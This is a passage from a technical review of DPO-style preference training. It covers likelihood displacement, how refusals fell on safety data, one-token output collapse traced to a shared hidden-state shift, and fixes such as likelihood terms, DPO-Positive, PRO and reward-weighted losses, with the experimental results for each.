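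For the refusal data, the researchers used a version of CHES that corrects for length. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful responses tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two harmful responses, also reduced refusals. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, fewer than 20 in all, the models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

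### Late declines and data from other models

In the refusal experiment, the probabilities of the preferred responses fell within a dozen updates. They can also rise first and fall much later. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *3D-Properties* with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred for at least one prompt, four were always dispreferred, and two never appeared in the data. The eight responses in the data each began with a probability of 0.12. Over 500 passes through the data, DPO first made the preferred responses more likely, then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

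Yan and colleagues describe three properties of DPO. The dispreferred response's probability drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to unseen text. To explain these properties, they show that as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to it grows without limit, while the gradient for the preferred response vanishes.

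This argument depends on whether change is measured in probability or log-probability. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 is tiny in probability, but in log-probability it is 0.7 nats, the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. DPO's gradients on the log-probabilities of the two responses are equal in size and shrink together. The paper's own appendix reports gradients of similar size on the logits of individual tokens. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the late decline than the exploding gradient is.

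Yan and colleagues expected displacement to be milder when a model is trained on its own responses, because its own dispreferred responses start out more likely. They tested this on competition mathematics with two Baichuan2 models, using solutions from the larger model, the dataset or a weaker model. GPT-4 graded the results.

| Source of preferred and dispreferred solutions | 13B model, full marks | 33B model, full marks |
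|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both from Baichuan2 33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset, Baichuan2 33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 33B, weaker model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset, weaker model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model behaved as predicted and did worst when both solutions came from elsewhere. (The solutions treated as its own came from the larger model, but the two models gave them similar log-probabilities.) Outside data barely hurt the larger model, which even improved slightly in the last row. The sources also differ in the quality and style of their solutions, so displacement is only one possible explanation. However, the dispreferred solutions lost probability most slowly in the best run, which fits the squeezing effect, since that effect is strongest for responses with low probability under the model.

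### Harmless, wrong and broken output

A fall in log-probability is not enough to predict what the model will write instead. In the refusal experiments, two runs lowered the probability of the preferred responses by similar amounts but had opposite effects on safety.

| Training on the refusal data | Preferred responses, Gemma | Preferred responses, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 nats | −48 nats | Fell sharply |
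| DPO on the 5% with the lowest CHES | −46 nats | −28 nats | Rose |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | +20 nats | +29 nats | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses from many models | +55 nats | +25 nats | Did not fall |

After filtering, the exact refusals in the data became far less likely, but the models refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone largely to refusals worded differently. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless.

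Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability matters also depends on where the response came from. Yuan and colleagues note that the model doesn't need to reproduce a response that is just the better of two attempts by a model still in training. But if the response is a correct worked solution or an answer from a much stronger model, a fall in its probability defeats the purpose of training on it.

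The harmful displacement in these studies mostly produced fluent text. Llama's pyramid-scheme email was well written, and the Baichuan2 models made more mistakes in mathematics but could still write solutions, as far as the grades show. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, its answers became much longer and their win rate dropped. They took the extra length as a sign of underdetermination. However, average answer length also grew under KTO, from 114 to 236, even though KTO does not compare responses in pairs, so length is a weak sign of displacement.

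They did see broken text in a more extreme test, though not from DPO. They discarded 99% of the desired responses in the dialogue data, kept all the undesired ones, and trained one model with KTO and another with a version of their own method. Both models produced many duplicate and meaningless tokens. KTO also has a fading weight, but it was not enough to prevent this. Making beta ten or a hundred times larger did not solve the problem either.

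DPO itself produced the repetitive "thank you for using me" answers Ren reported, after several passes over the same data. The refusal runs were much shorter, which may be why their output stayed fluent. That early in training, a model can still give many sensible responses besides the ones it no longer produces.

### Changing the balance of forces

Most of the fixes make the upward force on the preferred response stronger than the downward force on the dispreferred one. The earlier example, with ‖g_w‖² at 4, ‖g_l‖² at 9 and a dot product of 5, shows what this can achieve when the downward force stays at 1 and the upward force increases.

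| Upward force | Preferred response, in nats | Dispreferred response, in nats | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | 2 |

A moderate imbalance makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. A larger one makes both more likely, which is dangerous if the dispreferred response is harmful. In this example, every increase in the imbalance also slows the growth of the margin.

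Yuan and colleagues show that this conflict is general, because loosening the condition for the preferred response's probability to rise tightens the condition for the rejected response's probability to fall. They suggest dividing each gradient by its norm, which satisfies both conditions. In the example, this makes the upward force exactly 1.5 times the downward one.

#### Adding a likelihood term

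The simplest fix adds ordinary training on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(beta × m) − gamma × log p(y_w)

The new term pushes the preferred response up with a constant force, gamma, and leaves the formula for the downward force unchanged. As DPO's weight fades, the new term dominates. With beta and gamma both at 0.1, the upward force is three times as strong as the downward force at the start. When the margin reaches 30 nats, it is about 22 times as strong, and training is almost pure imitation of the preferred responses.

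In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, the losses with an explicit term for the preferred response consistently made that response more likely. On the refusal data, the term prevented the loss of safety, but filtering by CHES raised refusals more. Razin and colleagues tried three values of gamma and kept the one that produced the most refusals for each model, 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. If the term covers the whole response, as in their analysis, a value of 1 makes the upward force 21 times the downward one from the first step, so Gemma's run was closer to fine-tuning than to preference training.

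Guo and colleagues object to such additions because they may work against the original aim of learning from comparisons. In later experiments, the likelihood term also failed to stop models from collapsing onto a single word.

#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes harder on the preferred response only when necessary. They had seen preferred responses fall when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. As Yuan and colleagues set out the loss, it subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

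loss = −log σ(beta × m − lambda × max(0, log p_ref(y_w) − log p(y_w)))

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Once its likelihood falls below that level, the push to raise it is multiplied by (beta + lambda) / beta.

Because the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, it also changes the built-in weight. Suppose the preferred response has lost 40 nats and the dispreferred one 90, with beta at 0.1. The margin is 50 nats, so DPO's weight is only 0.007. With lambda also at 0.1, the penalty reduces the number inside the sigmoid from 5 to 1, which raises the weight to 0.27. The upward push on the preferred response is then twice the downward push on the dispreferred one.

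DPO-Positive thus makes the weight depend on how likely the preferred response is, as well as on the margin. It does not reduce the downward push on the dispreferred response, and in this example the higher weight makes that push stronger than it would be under DPO. Yuan and colleagues included the loss in their experiments on summaries, where the preferred responses became more likely throughout.

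#### Weakening the downward force

Yan and colleagues reduce the downward force instead of adding to the upward one. Their Flex-DPO gives each response its own beta, with a smaller value for the dispreferred response. The weight therefore also rises when the probabilities of both responses fall together. With betas of 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the dispreferred one, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.69 if both log-probabilities fall by 40 nats.

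Yan and colleagues tested Flex-DPO on mathematics, where it did better than DPO, IPO and SLiC. They also tested it on writing Chinese poems to strict formal rules, holding the preferred response's beta at 0.1 and lowering the rejected response's beta in steps. Below about 0.08, further reductions did not reliably help. They think that if the rejected response is pushed down too weakly, the method turns into fine-tuning and generalises less well. If so, the useful range on this task is narrow, since 0.08 is only a fifth below the standard 0.1.

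*DPO-Shift* also multiplies the dispreferred response's term by a factor below one. It reports that, as in the worked example, this makes the preferred response more likely but reduces the margin.

### A brake on each response's own probability

Guo and colleagues keep DPO's forces balanced and extend its regularizer, the part of the loss that restrains training. DPO's regularizer compares only the two responses in a pair, but in principle it could compare every possible response with every other. They prove that if training with this complete regularizer has an optimum, then preferred responses become more probable relative to text outside the data than they were under the reference model, and dispreferred responses become less so. This prevents both kinds of response from losing probability to other text.

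Comparing all possible responses is impossible in practice, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all text outside the data as a single response, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the responses in the data. This adds almost no computation.

For responses of ordinary length, the giant response has nearly all the probability both before and after training, so comparing a response with it is almost the same as comparing the response with its own starting probability. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 50 nats, this comparison pushes it back up, even if the dispreferred response's has fallen just as far.

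The brake must also be strong enough to stop the margin from growing. In DPO, its slope approaches one half but never exceeds the constant opposing push of one half, so the margin for a unanimous preference grows forever. Doubling the brake would make the margin settle at about 11 nats with beta at 0.1. PRO has an adjustable constant for strengthening the brake, and Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists whenever that constant is above a certain threshold.

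On the dialogue data, PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses, and neither answer length nor win rate changed much during training. The researchers also trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result across several values of beta.

| Test | DPO | PRO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 19.8% | 19.6% |
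| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 19.2 | 29.0 |

The gains are modest except on IFEval, so a well-tuned DPO run does not seem to lose much general quality through displacement.

The brake made a much larger difference in the test with only 1% of the desired responses, where the model had produced meaningless tokens and won 5.6% of comparisons. Making the brake seven times stronger raised the win rate to 57.2%, which is too high for a model that still wrote mostly nonsense and slightly above the 53.4% that the method achieved with all the data.

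## Experiments that trace one-word collapse to a shift in the hidden states

A preference loss with a built-in weight can still train a model to repeat one word. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found this in most of the models they trained with a loss whose weight fades much later than DPO's. They traced the failure to a change in the model's hidden states that lowers the probabilities of both responses. Such a change barely affects a loss that depends only on the difference between the responses.

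### A weight that fades late

Their main loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For a pair, with |y| for the number of tokens in a response,

d = log p(y_w) / |y_w| − log p(y_l) / |y_l|

loss = −log σ(beta × d)

The built-in weight, σ(−beta × d), has the same form as DPO's. The loss matches SimPO's, except that SimPO subtracts a constant, gamma, inside the sigmoid, so the preferred response has to lead by a set amount.

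Li and colleagues mostly used an unusually low beta of 0.12, whereas *SimPO* recommends values between 2.0 and 2.5. At 0.12, a pair still has nearly half its initial weight when the preferred response leads by 10 nats per token. DPO adds up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so the same lead on a 182-token response comes to 1,820 nats. With beta at 0.1, the weight is practically zero long before the margin reaches that size.

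They trained on two datasets. One consists of 5,383 lists from a driving task, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. On these lists, the loss rewards the model for picking the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The other dataset is UltraFeedback, which they used mostly as pairs. Most runs started from base models, which have had no instruction training, and trained only a small set of added parameters called an adapter. A standard-length run made three passes over the data, or 504 steps on the driving lists.

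### Good rankings and broken text

After standard training on the driving lists, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters gave the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated "textt", which the original model had ranked among the least likely tokens in its vocabulary. The log-probability of the preferred responses had fallen by about 11 nats per token, which makes a typical token roughly 60,000 times less likely.

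The researchers compared the trained model with the original at every position of 80 dispreferred responses to find where the probability had gone. "Textt" received 89% of the displaced probability.

The same training caused collapse in 14 of 17 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, within six times the standard training length. A run counted as collapsed if one token took most of the displaced probability or if most of the run's samples were degenerate.

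| Model | Training length | Displaced probability on the top token | Degenerate samples | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1× | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1× | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3× | 94% | 99% | A fragment of East Asian script |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3× | 27% | 80% | Forms of "collision" |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6× | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
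| Llama 3.2 3B | 6× | 44% | 11% | Ordinary tokens (no collapse) |

In three of the 14 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, most samples still looked normal. Li and colleagues explain that a model can finish a readable answer before it starts repeating, or can keep changing the surface form of its text, so counts of repeated phrases miss the problem. The count of 14 is based on where the models put their probability, and only 11 of them mostly wrote degenerate text. Three other models did not collapse, but two of them, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B, were trained for at most three times the standard length and might have collapsed later.

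Llama 2 also collapsed without adapters. When the researchers trained all of its parameters at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it collapsed onto "textt" by step 250. They had predicted a collapse between steps 200 and 300, because two earlier runs had collapsed at about the same sum of per-step learning rates. The result supports the suspicion that the unreported training length and learning rate of the DPO paper's failed baseline mattered.

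Li and colleagues repeated the two main Llama 2 settings, one on each dataset, with two more random seeds, and the models collapsed onto the same tokens each time. They ran almost everything else only once, and the comparison of 17 models used only the driving data, which is much narrower than ordinary preference data.

### A shift shared by both responses

In the output layer, each token's logit is the dot product of the token's weight vector and the hidden state. Razin and colleagues had shown that moving the hidden state to separate two tokens can raise the logit of an unrelated third token. Li and colleagues found a shift of this kind that is nearly the same everywhere, which they call the common-mode offset.

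To measure the shift, the researchers ran the original and the trained model on the same responses, subtracted one model's hidden state from the other's at every position, and averaged the differences. They did this separately for 900 responses in each of six runs. The median cosine similarity between one response's average and the overall average was above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The shifts for preferred and dispreferred responses were also closely aligned, with similarities between 0.83 and 0.996.

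Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text. Suppose that the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 and that the logit of "textt" is 20 nats lower. If the shift raises only the logit of "textt", the probabilities change as follows.

| Rise in the logit of "textt" | Rise divided by the gap of 20 | Probability of "textt" | Change in log-probability of the favourite |
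|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.3% | −0.003 nats |
| 20 | 1 | 33% | −0.4 nats |
| 25 | 1.25 | 98.7% | −4.3 nats |
| 30 | 1.5 | 99.99% | −9.3 nats |

The token probabilities barely change until the rise approaches the gap, and then "textt" becomes the dominant token within a few nats. The log-probabilities of all other tokens fall by the same amount. If this happens at every position of both responses, their average log-probabilities fall together and d stays about the same, so neither the loss nor its weight reflects the damage.

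The measurements fit this explanation. In four collapsed runs, adding the shift alone to the original model lowered the scores of held-out preferred and dispreferred responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. For Llama 2 on the driving lists, scores fell by 65.1 nats per token for preferred responses and 65.2 for dispreferred ones.

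This explains why the loss does not stop the shift, but it explains less well why the shift grows. The shift grows partly because all positions and responses share the model's parameters, so an update for one position also moves the hidden states at others. Raising the probability of an unrelated token is also an easy way to make a dispreferred response less likely, and the loss hardly penalises the equal drop in the preferred response's probability.

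Ordinary fine-tuning also produces a shared shift. When the researchers trained Llama 2 only to imitate the preferred driving responses, for three times the standard length, the shift raised no token's logit by more than 3.4 nats. After equally long training with the ranking loss, the shift raised the top token's logit by about 75 nats.

DPO also moves the hidden states in a shared direction when training goes well. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the shifts on different prompts had similarities in the high 0.9s with their average. Pushing the original model's hidden states a little along the preference direction improved its behaviour, but pushing them further made its answers drift away from the request. A shared shift is therefore not a sign of collapse by itself, because its size and direction also matter.

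### Keeping, hiding, injecting and removing the shift

A shift that accompanies collapse could still be a side effect, so Li and colleagues manipulated it in four ways.

They first separated the shared shift from the rest of the training's effect. When they added only this shift to the original model's hidden states, the collapse token became the most likely one at nearly every position of the dispreferred responses. Adding only the part of the change that varied by position rarely did this. This part slightly reduced the collapse, since the shift alone made the token the most likely one more often than the full trained state did.

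During training, they also subtracted the average shift from the hidden states of the dispreferred responses before computing the scores, and treated the subtracted amount as a constant when computing gradients. Raising one token's probability at every position then no longer lowered the dispreferred scores. In the main Llama 2 setting, the shift kept most of its size but no longer pointed towards any single token, and the model did not collapse.

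Next, they injected the shift from the collapsed model into a copy of the original model without preference training. The copy repeated the collapse token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to cause collapse. Removing the component that raised this token made the model collapse onto another one, which suggests that the shift favours a group of tokens and the model repeats the one it favours most.

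Finally, they subtracted the shift's effect from the collapsed Llama 2 model's logits while it generated text by always choosing the most likely token.

| Subtracted while writing | Degenerate samples, out of 60 prompts | Log-probability per token, preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.4 |
| The effect on "textt" only | 22% | −8.7 |
| Half of the whole effect | 0% | −4.7 |
| The whole effect | 7% | −5.3 |

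The recovered model wrote normal text but did not use the driving task's answer format, which it had never learned. So ranking the responses almost perfectly had not taught it to write them.

The injection and removal tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the repetition, because the researchers could switch the repetition on and off without further training. The evidence that hiding the shift prevents collapse is narrower, since it comes mainly from one setting. The researchers also tested whether the overall size of the logits caused the collapse. A penalty that cut one measure of logit size by a factor of 2.5 still left 65% of the displaced probability on one token, compared with 74% without the penalty.

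### Rare tokens instead of likely ones

The squeezing effect that Ren described moves probability to the token that the model already favours. Most of the collapse tokens in these experiments were very unlikely under the original models, which typically gave them logits 17 to 39 nats below that of the favoured token.

The output layer may explain this. Each logit is a dot product of the hidden state and a token's output-layer weights, so the same shift has a larger effect on tokens with large weights. Most of the single tokens that took over in the adapter runs on driving data were in the top 1% by size of weights and never appeared in WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that did not collapse, the tokens with the largest weights are common word fragments. The shift strongly favoured the fragment "e", but the trained model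 ranked it first at only 29% of positions, and the model's samples remained almost as fluent as before.

Collapse does not require large numbers, however. On UltraFeedback, Llama 2 collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary token, and the shift alone again made it the most likely token almost everywhere.

The two mechanisms may explain different failures, or different parts of the same failure. Squeezing more naturally explains the common word "when" in the DPO paper's failed summaries. But a shared shift in the hidden states can also favour ordinary words, and nobody measured the hidden states of that model.

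### Demand, or how long a loss keeps pushing

Li and colleagues then compared losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They describe each loss by its "demand", the per-token margin at which the loss's weight has fallen to about 1% of its initial value. For these losses, the weight falls that far when the number inside the sigmoid reaches 5.

1. The per-token loss multiplies the average difference by 0.12, so its demand is 5 / 0.12, or about 42 nats.
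2. SimPO with beta at 2.5 and gamma at 1 needs 5 / 2.5 nats plus another 1 / 2.5 to make up for gamma, which gives 2.4.
3. DPO with beta at 0.1 needs a margin of 5 / 0.1, or 50 nats, but over the whole response. The responses had 182 tokens on average, so its demand is about 0.3 nats per token.

Demand therefore expresses how soon the weight fades. They compare it with the initial gap between the collapse token and the model's most likely token, which was 17.5 nats at the median position. Only the per-token loss at low beta keeps pushing past that gap.

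In the table, the dose is the rise in the collapse token's logit divided by this gap, as in the "textt" example. The last column shows how often a reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. All runs used Llama 2 7B unless the table lists another model.

| Loss | Training length | Demand, in nats | Dose | Displaced probability on the top token | Degenerate samples | Wins |
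|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token with reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token with reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 89% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama 3.1 8B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 45% | 86% | 3% |
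| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

The per-token loss has a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, but the model still collapsed, so a built-in weight is not enough to prevent this.

Adding the reference model did not help either. In this loss, as in DPO, the reference model affects training only through each example's weight and does not penalise drift directly. An explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model might still work.

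#### Where demand falls short

SimPO's weight should have faded well before the collapse token could catch up. SimPO did not collapse at the standard training length, but it did when all parameters were trained for three times as long. A likely reason is that demand limits the margin but not the shift. The shift barely changes the margin, so it can keep growing on the little weight that is left.

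SimPO damaged the base model even without causing one-word collapse. The trained model produced strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts do not detect, and the reward model scored the original model's answer higher on about nine prompts in ten. Injecting SimPO's hidden-state shift into the original model did not reproduce these strings, so they seem to have another cause.

The starting model made a large difference. Li and colleagues also ran SimPO's official recipe on a Llama 3 model that its developers had already fine-tuned on conversations. After standard-length training, it won 63% of comparisons with its starting model. After training three times as long, it won only 34% but still had not collapsed. *SimPO* reports no collapse "with proper tuning", though it warns that a model without an explicit tie to the reference model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

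The results that are hardest for the demand account to explain come from varying beta. The researchers lowered DPO's beta from 0.1 to as little as 0.0003, where the demand is about 92 nats per token, more than twice the demand of the loss that caused the collapse. The displaced probability gradually became more concentrated, but almost none of it went to rare tokens, and the dose never passed one. When the models always chose the most likely token, at most 37% of their answers were repetitive, compared with 27% for the original model. The researchers also raised the per-token loss's beta to 10, which reduced its demand to 0.5 nats. The models no longer collapsed onto a single token, but at least 78% of their answers were repetitive under the same test.

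Demand therefore predicts which per-token runs collapse onto a single token, but it does not explain why summing log-probabilities is so much safer than averaging them in these experiments.

The runs with a tiny beta are also evidence about the effect of DPO's weight. With beta at 0.0003, a pair whose margin has reached 1,000 nats still has a weight of 0.43, so training is close to the unweighted objective. If these runs moved the model as far as normal ones, nearly unweighted DPO can train for several passes over the data without collapsing. They may not have moved it as far, because a tiny beta also shrinks the gradients unless the optimiser rescales them.

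Summing log-probabilities does not always prevent degenerate text. When *SimPO* removed the division by length from its loss, the model produced long, repetitive text. That version had no reference model, and its weight would have faded even sooner than DPO's unless beta was also much lower. DPO's comparison with the reference offsets some of the advantage that a summed loss gives to long responses. The reference model may therefore matter for summed scores, even though it did not prevent collapse with averaged ones.

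Averaging works well in practice with a larger beta. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), reports on two families of openly released models, both describe training with a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length. Both set beta to 5, for a demand of about 1 nat per token. *Tulu 3* compares this version with plain DPO and SimPO, and only this version improved on the starting model overall. The beta of 0.12 that led to collapse is about forty times smaller, and the Tulu and Olmo models had already had instruction training, so the collapse experiments describe an extreme setting rather than common practice.

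### Ranking accuracy and judged quality

Across 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, the more accurately a model ranked held-out pairs, the less often a reward model preferred its answers to the original model's. The rank correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second reward model.

Much of this correlation comes from a split between two groups. Five runs, including all three with DPO, ranked 63% to 64% of pairs correctly and won 64% to 68% of comparisons. Eleven others, which used the per-token loss, SimPO or variants that hid the shift without a likelihood term, ranked 67% to 76% correctly but won at most 26%. Ranking accuracy therefore can't be used to choose between such runs, but the correlation does not show that better ranking itself damages the text, because the runs also differed in loss and training length.

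*SimPO* found a similar divergence when changing only gamma. Raising gamma kept improving ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

### Penalising the shift

Computing the loss without the shift leaves most of the shift in the model, so Li and colleagues added a direct penalty. One version penalises the size of the shift. Another penalises the largest rise it causes in any token's logit, which allows the shift to grow as long as it does not favour a particular token. On the driving lists, they combined these penalties with a likelihood term, which is ordinary training on the preferred response. Other researchers had used this term against likelihood displacement.

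They compared the combination with the likelihood term alone, DPO-Positive, and N-DPO, which keeps the responses' average log-probabilities close to the reference. The figures are for Llama 2 after three times the standard training.

| Method | Displaced probability on the top token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | 71%, on a rare token | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78%, on a rare token | 18% |
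| DPO-Positive | 81%, on a rare token | 24% |
| Likelihood term, with the shift hidden and penalised | 20%, on an ordinary token | 6–12% |

All three methods that did not control the shift let probability concentrate on a single rare token. A likelihood term limits the damage only at the positions where it applies, and in some runs the collapse moved to positions after the end of the desired answer. But the likelihood term alone produced the least degenerate text in the samples, less even than the full combination. The collapse still showed in the model's probabilities, but mostly not in answers of normal length.

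Models trained with the likelihood term also did better in the judged comparisons on UltraFeedback. The model trained with that term alone won 64% of comparisons with the original, and the model trained with the full combination won 65%. Reducing the weight of the likelihood term from 1 to 0.1 lowered the combination's win rate to 52%. A model trained by hiding and penalising the shift, without any likelihood term, won only 17%. Controlling the shift prevents collapse onto one token, but good text seems to depend mainly on continued training on good answers.

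The combination also prevented collapse in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it reduced ranking accuracy by at most two percentage points where the researchers could compare it with an uncontrolled run. They had set the strength of the penalties on the driving data. At six times the standard length, which they tested only on two OLMo models, about half of the displaced probability went to punctuation and the end-of-text marker despite both penalties. A further penalty, on the part of the change that varies by position, prevented this in OLMo 3, but in OLMo 2 the probability moved to rare tokens and to cycles through the forms of one word.

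## Trials of other ways to weight preference examples

The penalties on the hidden-state shift add new terms to the loss. Many researchers try to improve on DPO more simply, by changing how much each pair, or part of a pair, counts. DPO gives the most weight to pairs with a negative margin, which training has so far moved in the wrong direction, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

Most of the trials below were designed to improve answers, not to prevent repeated words, so they measured win rates and benchmark scores. A good win rate rules out a model that repeats one word, but it can't show how close a training run came to breaking down. Only the trial by Xie and colleagues reports repeated tokens.

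### A trivial pair that outweighs an important one

In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use two preference pairs to show how DPO-style weights can favour the wrong pair. They train small neural networks to solve planning problems, such as choosing which places to visit on a limited travel budget to maximise the total prize. The network proposes many routes for each problem, and any two routes with different totals form a preference pair. The totals are exact, so the researchers know how much better one route is than the other.

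Their starting point is the DPO loss without a reference model, so a pair's weight depends on how much more probable the network finds the better route. With their version of beta at 0.05, the two pairs get these weights:

| Pair | Lead of the better route in reward | Lead in log-probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.50 |
| Trivial | 0.01 | −50 nats | 0.92 |

The trivial pair gets almost twice the weight, although it hardly matters which of its two routes the network picks. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

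added weight = 1 + lambda × reward gap / average reward gap in the batch

They set lambda to 0.5 or 1, depending on the problem. If these two pairs made up a whole batch, a lambda of 0.5 would double the important pair's weight to 1.00 and leave the other's almost unchanged at 0.92, so the important pair would count only slightly more. With a lambda of 1, the weights would be 1.50 and 0.93.

The researchers trained networks on problems with 100 places and tested them on larger ones. With 100 places, the method barely changed the average prize, from 33.26 to 33.29. With 500 places, it raised the prize from 35.7 to 74.9, close to the 81.1 of a specialised conventional solver. On another problem type, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, it made no real difference with 500 places.

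These results do not isolate the effect of the added weight, because the main runs also train every pair in the reverse direction with a weight of one. For a pair with an average reward gap and lambda at 0.5, this has the same effect as if 60% of voters preferred the better route and 40% the worse one. The margin then settles at about 8 nats instead of growing forever, which could itself make the network more stable. The added weight probably also helps by itself, because training curves for a version without the reverse term still show steadier average route quality than with unweighted pairs. The networks produce routes, not text, so the trial is not direct evidence about repeated words.

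### Where the quality gap enters the loss

A reward model can supply similar gaps for language-model data, and there are several ways to use them. Zhang and colleagues put the gap outside the sigmoid. They say that BOPO, another method for planning problems, scales the difference inside the sigmoid, which amounts to giving each pair its own beta. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO with an offset (ODPO), which uses labelled rewards to set a different target margin for each pair.

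These choices have very different effects on how soon a pair's weight fades. For a pair with a large gap and a base beta of 0.1, the table shows the strength of the push, as a multiple of that beta, when the designer doubles the loss, doubles the pair's own beta, or subtracts an offset of 2 inside the sigmoid.

| Margin in nats | Plain DPO | Loss doubled | Beta doubled | Offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
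| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Doubling the loss on an important pair doubles the strength of the push at every margin. Doubling beta makes the push stronger at the start, but it fades at a smaller margin. Adding an offset delays the fading by 20 nats, which is the offset divided by beta. All three methods give the important pair more weight at the start. But if models break down because the push lasts too long, offsets should make a breakdown more likely and larger betas should make it less likely.

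#### A learned offset

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, train a second model, a discriminator, to tell preferred responses from dispreferred ones, and use its output to set the offset for each pair. Let d(y) be the probability that the discriminator gives to response y being a preferred one. The number inside the sigmoid is then

beta × (log p(y_w) − log p(y_l)) − beta × (log [d(y_w) / (1 − d(y_w))] − log [d(y_l) / (1 − d(y_l))])

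The more clearly the discriminator separates the two responses, the more likely the preferred one must become relative to the other before the weight fades. IRPO's loss omits the reference model, so that model's initial mistakes no longer affect the weight. In the earlier example, DPO's weight dropped to 0.27 although the dispreferred response was still 20 nats more likely. IRPO's weight would be 0.88 there, even if the discriminator scored both responses equally.

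One version of IRPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response. That makes it almost the same as SimPO, except that SimPO uses one fixed offset for all pairs, which developers tune by hand. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show how much the learned offsets help:

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO, fixed offset | IRPO, learned offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.0% | 43.5% | 41.3% |
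| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer labels | 46.6% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 21.8% | 17.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4% | 32.8% | 28.0% |

The learned offsets beat DPO in every comparison but beat the fixed offset in only one. They save developers from searching for the best constant, but knowing which pairs differ most seems to have improved answer quality less than a well-chosen constant did. Jang and colleagues measured win rates and scores on reasoning tests but did not measure repetition.

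### More weight on text the model would write

The model in training might never write some of the responses in UltraFeedback. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, therefore give more weight to pairs whose responses are likely under the current model. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by w(y_w) × w(y_l), where

w(y) = exp(log p(y) / number of tokens in y)

The added weight for a pair is the typical probability of a token in the preferred response multiplied by the typical probability of a token in the dispreferred one. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, the added weight is 0.05. The researchers recompute the weights at every step and treat them as constants when computing gradients.

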